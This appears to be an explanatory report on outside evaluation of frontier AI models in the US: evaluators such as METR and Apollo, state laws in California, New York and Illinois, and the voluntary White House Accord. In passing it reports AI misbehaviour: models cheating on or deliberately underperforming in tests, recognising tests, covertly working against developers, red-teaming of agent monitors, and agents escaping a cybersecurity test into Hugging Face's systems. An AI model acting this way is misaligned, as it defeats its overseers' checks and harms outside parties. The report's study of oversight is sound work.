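# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI in the United States without a federal law

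## What external evaluators of AI do and how they came to matter

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, an outside organization tests an AI company's models or examines its safety practices. The organization is called either an external evaluator or a third-party evaluator. The companies involved, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others.

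Other dangerous industries became subject to outside inspection through laws, often passed after disasters. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a new medicine only after a preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recount in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). No US federal law requires a frontier AI developer to let anyone else check its claim that a new model is safe enough to release.

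Developers' own staff do most of the checking of frontier AI models, and outsiders can check them only if the developer lets them in. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators have to "stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. In April 2026, the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected to this arrangement in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe to release, but that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should be the one to decide that.

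### Five kinds of work

"Evaluation" covers several jobs that have little in common except that outsiders do them.

Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example in hacking, biology or AI research. The evaluator gives the model tasks and scores the results. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) looks mainly at how far models can work unaided and whether they can speed up AI research. It often reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

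Evaluators also check whether a model's scores reflect its abilities, because a model might deliberately underperform or cheat to score higher. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" of questions also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, though this added confidence depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

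Alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to deceive, exceed its instructions or work against its developer's intentions when it could do otherwise. Apollo Research took on such an evaluation at OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will have access to selected models (some of them unreleased), training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions. It will judge whether the models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect this. A particular weakness of such tests is evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise a test and behave differently while it lasts.

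Safeguard testing means attacking the defences around a model, such as the refusals trained into it or the monitors that watch AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, usually with tools such as a web browser. In March 2026 METR published an account of red-teaming (attacking with permission) the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an Anthropic employee started the collaboration. Brundage and colleagues point out that in penetration testing, a similar practice in computer security, an easy break-in shows that the defence is weak, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it would withstand a stronger attacker.

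Outsiders also review risk reports, in which a developer argues how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. The reviewer judges whether the argument holds. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the argument for this conclusion. Its staff read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence from Anthropic, in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as a result.

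METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the claim imprecise about which tasks it covered, and thought it did not extend to simple reasoning, such as recognizing that the model is being tested. Anthropic's conclusions about the model's tendencies and the reliability of monitoring may therefore have been overconfident. METR also judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance, though the public could not verify this.

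Finally, evaluators investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then examined what the agents had done and why. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

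### Evaluation and audit

People often call all of this auditing. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) used the word for an early test of Anthropic's models. The six technology companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary statement of 29 September 2026, agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording, which appears in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), seems to treat the two as interchangeable.

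In the strict sense, an audit is an examination of a company or product against a stated standard to judge whether it meets that standard, as when a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They use assessment to cover both, and define an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party gives outsiders assurance that a company's information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

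Frontier AI mostly lacks an agreed standard to audit against. Organisations differ over what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and the criteria for passing or failing often stay implicit, as the same authors complain. In its 2025 review, METR could therefore agree that the risk was low, but it could not find that Anthropic had complied with an outside rule on how low the risk must be. Brundage and colleagues still count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", because their definition of an audit includes checking a company's claims. Under the stricter definition, it was only a review. They also say that auditing in the full sense they advocate, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist when they wrote.

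The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, issued AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted. It includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR describes it as setting "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation. It does not set a threshold that a model must meet, so a company can truthfully announce that outsiders evaluated its model even if the evaluation had no passing mark.

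### Who the evaluators are

Most organisations in the field are small, and many are nonprofits, though a few large consulting firms are now entering it. Beth Barnes founded METR, one of the best known, in 2022 after three years at OpenAI. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and separated from ARC in December 2023. Barnes thought a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been among OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside.

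The other nonprofits have narrower fields. SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology. Redwood Research studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues class as a nonprofit alongside METR, works on covert misbehaviour. Under its November 2026 arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce is responsible for finding gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum.

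Among the firms, Irregular specialises in security. Vals AI builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to measure how models perform on the work of particular industries. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to test safeguards inside Anthropic and assess whether models will behave in line with human values, according to CNBC (2026). Goodfire is the least like an external evaluator, because its work is closer to engineering help than to checking a developer's claims on the public's behalf. It works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and at OpenAI it will analyse models during training to help with debugging. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for that work, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers.

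Two government bodies do similar testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is an office of the US Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with developers. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have given both bodies deeper access before release than most evaluators get, and the two bodies found safety problems that the developers fixed before releasing the models.

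Government and private testing also overlap. In February 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute chose the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would develop tests together, Scale would run them, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute.

### How the practice grew

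Pre-release testing by invitation began in earnest with GPT-4 and Claude, on which METR (then ARC Evals) published its first report in March 2023. Semafor reported that December that the testers, to stay impartial, had told Anthropic little about how they planned to probe its models, and that Anthropic later concluded that sharing more information in advance would have helped them find worrying behaviour. The leading companies still rarely commissioned outside examinations, and published them even more rarely. According to TIME, METR was the only safety-testing organisation that had worked with leading AI companies as of early 2024, and Barnes was among the researchers who feared that lawmakers and executives were relying heavily on safety tests that did not yet exist.

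In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a protocol by which a developer undertakes to keep the risks of its most advanced models at an acceptable level. Twelve developers have published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2024, several companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the signatories pledged, among other things, to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluation of models.

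The list of reports on METR's website gives a rough idea of the pace of its evaluations. The first entry on a particular model after March 2023 was on GPT-4o, in August 2024. By September 2026 there were 15 such entries, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three, produced with no company involvement, all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Developers of the leading American models keep the weights closed, so METR can test those models without the developer only once they are on public sale. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it occasionally does so.

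The same list shows that the work changed in October 2025. Every earlier entry is a test of one or more models. On 23 October, METR published a review of the methods behind OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model with public weights. Five days later, it published a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, which Anthropic had written as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) presents risk assessment as a new line of work. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on the danger of models automating AI research in May.

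The Frontier Risk Report, also published in May, covered how several developers use AI internally. The companies had no right to approve its publication, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an organisation devoted to auditing, had launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. It has since run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

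Evaluators had reason to look beyond individual models about to be released. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a safety test, was a recent example. Axios found that month that evaluators were already under strain. Some said they were getting days with a new model rather than the weeks they once had, and several testers might share one connection with a usage cap.

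The breach turned evaluation from a specialist activity into a political issue. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and for independent testing before release. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected that the companies, which had stock-market listings ahead, were also seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed this. Two months earlier, CNBC observed in October, evaluators had "occupied a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. Now its largest companies wanted their help, but no one had settled who would fund them, what they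 would see or whom they would report to.

In earlier outside work, companies mostly brought in researchers to assess a model's capabilities and find safety loopholes the company had missed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership, with Accenture, in mid-September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord, which has no legal force.

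## What federal and state law requires of AI developers

Congress has passed no binding law to accompany the White House Accord. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier developer to admit an evaluator, publish the evaluator's findings or hold back a model the evaluator considers dangerous. Testing by CAISI before release is also voluntary, and an executive order of June 2026 only set out how companies may offer the government early access. Three states have passed their own frontier AI laws, and one of them, Illinois, will require an outside audit starting in 2028.

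### What federal law already reaches

Federal law lets the government restrict who uses a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Export controls govern who may have a technology, but they don't require anyone to test the model first or show outsiders the results.

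The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has a broader power under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bars unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. A developer could face an FTC case if it advertised an independent safety test that never took place, or if it published an evaluator's good results and hid the bad ones. A developer that commissioned no test and didn't claim to have done so would not have deceived anyone about testing.

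The FTC might also be able to act on broken promises. If a signatory of the Accord quietly dropped its promise to work with an outside evaluator, the agency could argue that the company had misled its customers. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to those customers, which could be hard if the customer is a business that bought a coding tool and never heard of the Accord.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and companies that settle with it sometimes accept years of outside assessments, as Facebook did over privacy. Such a settlement is probably the closest existing federal law comes to forcing an outside examination on a frontier developer, and the FTC would first need grounds to accuse the company of a violation.

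Securities law works similarly, but it protects investors instead of customers. A company that offers shares to the public must describe the material risks of the investment, and the fraud rules also cover private share sales. Anthropic and OpenAI both have stock-market listings ahead, so their lawyers may have to decide whether investors need to know about an evaluator's unwelcome finding. But the test is whether the finding matters to an investor, and a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people may not meet it. The rules also don't require the company to look for that danger.

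### The duties that three states share

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025) and is the only one of the three state laws whose main duties already apply. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to go beyond transparency and reporting and require a yearly independent audit.

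The laws share much of their wording. Each covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and each reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control.

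Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which of them cross the computing threshold. Using estimates the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, which would leave out Anthropic and Google. The count is probably too low, since developers seldom publish these figures and the New York and Illinois laws also count computing used to fine-tune a model after its original training. Official filings should settle the question, because both states will require large frontier developers to file statements naming their owners and contacts, and Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

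The central duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a document on how it approaches catastrophic risk, including how it sets the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous. The developer chooses those thresholds. New York requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each matter, not just how they "approach" it, as in California.

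New York and Illinois both require a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A developer could presumably meet this requirement by writing that it brings in outsiders when it sees fit. A more definite promise would make an otherwise voluntary evaluation a legal duty, because both states penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer can also change its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

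New York's legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks a voluntary best practice, but said that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. CSIS found that, across the states, bills close to existing company practice passed and more demanding ones failed.

A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but the developer can comply by reporting that none did. It can also publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to read it and object before the model is out. Under the New York and Illinois laws, giving a model to someone to evaluate doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can give testers access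 months before release without having to publish anything.

**Risks from internal use.** Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York they will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency. The requirement covers the period before public release, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks evaluators should worry about. But developers write the summaries themselves, and New York and Illinois exempt them from public records requests.

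**Incident reports.** California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. (The Illinois Act as signed sets 72 hours, although CSIS lists Illinois with the 15-day states.) All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

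The New York and Illinois laws define an incident narrowly. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have qualified. No report described deaths or injuries, so only the clause on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents did escape their limits, but during a cybersecurity test, and lawyers could dispute whether that test was "designed to elicit this behavior".

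**Whistleblowers.** California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. New York's legislature removed similar protection from the first version of its bill, according to CSIS. The Illinois protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't seem to cover external evaluators, who work for someone else even when they sit in the developer's offices. An embedded evaluator who thought a developer was concealing a danger would first have to check the confidentiality terms in their own contract. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have protected some contractors as well.

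**False statements.** All three laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban may matter more for evaluation than the FTC's power, because the state does not have to prove that a statement affected a customer's choice. A developer that misreported an evaluator's conclusions about catastrophic risk would clearly risk violating these laws.

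Only state attorneys general can sue for the main penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws state that they create no right for private parties to sue. After a hearing, the Illinois emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership filing. The main penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each later violation.

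### The audit that only Illinois kept

Lawmakers in New York, California and Michigan have tried to require outside checks on AI developers. New York's bill, as introduced, would have made large developers retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and that legislators removed it. In California, senators added a third-party requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, a month after an expert report commissioned by Newsom recommended third-party evaluation. The requirement was removed later that summer, before the bill reached him. Both states instead require developers to disclose whether third parties took part in their evaluations. A Michigan bill still contains an audit requirement, but it is far from passing.

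The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". It clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it rules out one that also sells the developer a large consulting contract.

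The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

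The Act lets the state's emergency management agency and attorney general request the report, but they too get it "with redactions". The drafters evidently thought that either office might obtain an unredacted copy, because another clause exempts any such copy from public records law. An attorney general who sued could presumably demand one. Otherwise, nobody outside the company and its auditor has a clear right to read the whole report.

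This is an audit in the strict sense, but the auditor mostly checks the developer against its own framework. If a company sets a lax threshold for dangerous hacking ability and keeps to it, the auditor can report full compliance. The Act also doesn't mention testing models. An auditor could argue that it needs to run some tests to verify the published results, and "reasonably necessary" might be broad enough to support this. But a firm that only reads documents and interviews staff would probably satisfy the law. An adverse report doesn't stop a release, though it would embarrass the company and give the attorney general material for a case over the underlying violation.

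Even so, the duty requires an outside examination and public disclosure of the result, both of which are left to the developer everywhere else in the country. Chan's remark that evaluators have to stay on a company's good side applies less to an auditor the company is required to have, although the company still chooses which one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
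| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ training operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports within 72 hours, ownership filing every two years | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection, yearly ownership filing, yearly audit |
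| Must an outsider check? | No; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | No; same disclosure | Yes, for compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### Attempts to override the states

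Congress can preempt these laws and courts can strike them down, and there have been several attempts to get rid of them since 2025. The first was a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025. The vote left state law unchanged, but a later Congress could pass a similar moratorium.

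President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), presents the order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the powers that Congress has already given each agency.

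The Justice Department's part was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. According to NT Lakis, its targets are state AI laws that unconstitutionally interfere with interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal rules, or are otherwise unlawful. Federal law preempts state law that conflicts with it, but preemption is a weak ground against the frontier safety laws because there is no federal frontier safety law. That leaves the argument that one state is in effect regulating the whole country's AI industry. New York's lawyers can answer that its Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, though that may not be a complete answer for a product people use everywhere. A challenge would block the Act only if a judge agreed with it.

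The order directs the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that have them. These states can keep their laws if they forgo that funding.

The executive order also involves two independent regulators, according to the legal alert *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025). It calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. A binding standard could displace state reporting rules, but the commission would have to show that its authority over communications extends to AI developers, which is doubtful. The order also calls for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on how the FTC Act applies to AI models and when it preempts state law. This statement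 is aimed at state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, on the theory that such laws compel deception. But rules on publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor don't require a model to output anything. A policy statement also only sets out how an agency reads its statute, and courts and states can read it differently.

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. CSIS describes them as a lean document that calls for light national rules and the preemption of existing and future state AI laws. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them. If it did, the resulting law could preempt all three state laws, which the executive order can't do, and could end the Illinois audit requirement before any audits begin.

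None of this seems to have deterred the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker here than for AI law in general, because the audit is the only large difference among the three statutes. A company that met the Illinois requirements would probably have met most of the requirements in the other two.

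The states have also prepared for a federal law. New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can accept a federal regime in place of its whole Act, but only if that regime also requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

November's elections changed the terms of the dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on frontier AI, so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than itself. This approach, called floor preemption, would leave a stricter Illinois audit requirement in place. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to this change. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but their 56 Senate seats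 are fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and they are well short of the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto.

### What the law compels, and when

As of the start of December 2026, no US law requires any of the work that external evaluators do. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third parties helped assess a new model, to keep any commitments about third parties in their frameworks, and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. New York will impose the same duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will start requiring its own incident reports and ownership filings on the same day.

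The Illinois audit in 2028 will be the first compulsory outside examination. The Act sets no deadline within the year for completing the audit, so the first published reports may not appear until late 2028 or after. They will cover compliance, so they will most resemble the reviews of risk reports that METR already does by invitation, though auditors will have less room to disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

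Everything else depends on the developer's consent. The developer decides whether outsiders may test a model for dangerous capabilities or deception, attack its safeguards, see it before release, or work inside the company. If an accident meets the legal definition, the developer must tell the state what happened, but it need not let an independent party investigate. If an evaluator advises against a release, the developer can still release the model.

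## The case for keeping evaluation voluntary

The Trump administration wants outside evaluation to keep requiring the developer's consent. When the White House presented its Accord with six technology companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Other supporters of voluntary evaluation, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, see it as a stopgap until Congress writes a law. OpenAI also says it would prefer a federal requirement. The two camps share some arguments for acting without a law today, but they disagree about whether one should follow.

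### What the Accord commits its signatories to

The Accord is a single page subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Amodei.

Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. It will have an internal team check that these controls work. It will also bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to judge independently whether they work as they should, according to the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces.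 An independent board committee will receive reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The promise about evaluators covers only an assessment of the company's controls. It does not require the evaluator to measure what a model can do or judge whether the model is safe to release. If a company's monitoring works as designed but the design overlooks a danger, the evaluator could truthfully report that the controls are operating as intended.

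The Accord also leaves most of the practical questions open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The clause on evaluators doesn't specify how often evaluations should happen, what evaluators may see or what would make them independent. It provides only for the board committee to read the findings, so a company could keep its promise without publishing anything. The signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under evaluation will settle many of these details themselves.

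The administration prefers voluntary evaluation for now but hasn't ruled out a law. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies say they are committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them, but the accord also allows that it may one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to make the framework binding. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

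### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei (2026) had already promised more than this on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as a possible example. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "not just completed ...".

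According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the arrangement described in the essay would give evaluators desks, entry badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and let them speak directly to staff. They could publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive information, but it couldn't redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the arrangement would be permanent and that the commitment took effect immediately.

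Amodei's reason for all this was that, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considered this the essay's most important concession.

Sam Altman replied on X the same day. He agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI also wanted companies to agree with assessors on scope and access before testing began, and to be able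 to protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope in advance gives the company a say in which questions the evaluator asks, which employee-like access would not.

### Why a law might be premature

One argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to evaluate these systems well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't figured out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Evaluation gets harder as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation in the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to be sure that results are very informative outside the test settings.

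If Congress required particular tests today, companies might still be running and passing them long after researchers had found better ones. The state laws already give reason to worry about writing fixed numbers into law, since CSIS estimates that their computing threshold may not cover Anthropic or Google.

The immaturity of the science is a good argument against writing a test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring evaluation at all. The Illinois law requires an audit without naming any tests. A federal law could similarly guarantee evaluators time and access while letting them decide what to measure. The immaturity of the science also weakens voluntary evaluation, since a test too unreliable to put in a statute is also a poor basis for a company's claim that its model is safe.

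Speed is a better reason to start without a law. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, but the first audits can't begin until 2028. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, with some exclusions, within five weeks of Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private evaluators, thinks the interim practice is worth developing. Legislators could at least learn from it what access evaluators need, and which redactions lead to disputes, before writing rules about either.

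Voluntary terms can also be changed more quickly than a statute. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had apparently shifted.

But a company can tighten its terms just as quickly. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that it had chosen credible partners "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". He also argued that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged, and that OpenAI seemed to be retreating from that pledge. OpenAI instead cited the Accord promises, which are much easier to keep.

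### Why compulsion might backfire

Supporters of voluntary evaluation also expect companies to share more with evaluators they invite than with inspectors they are required to admit. A company that invites an evaluator can choose one it trusts, and it may learn about flaws that its own staff missed. But an inspector's findings can become evidence in a case against the company, so its lawyers have reason to hand over only what the law requires.

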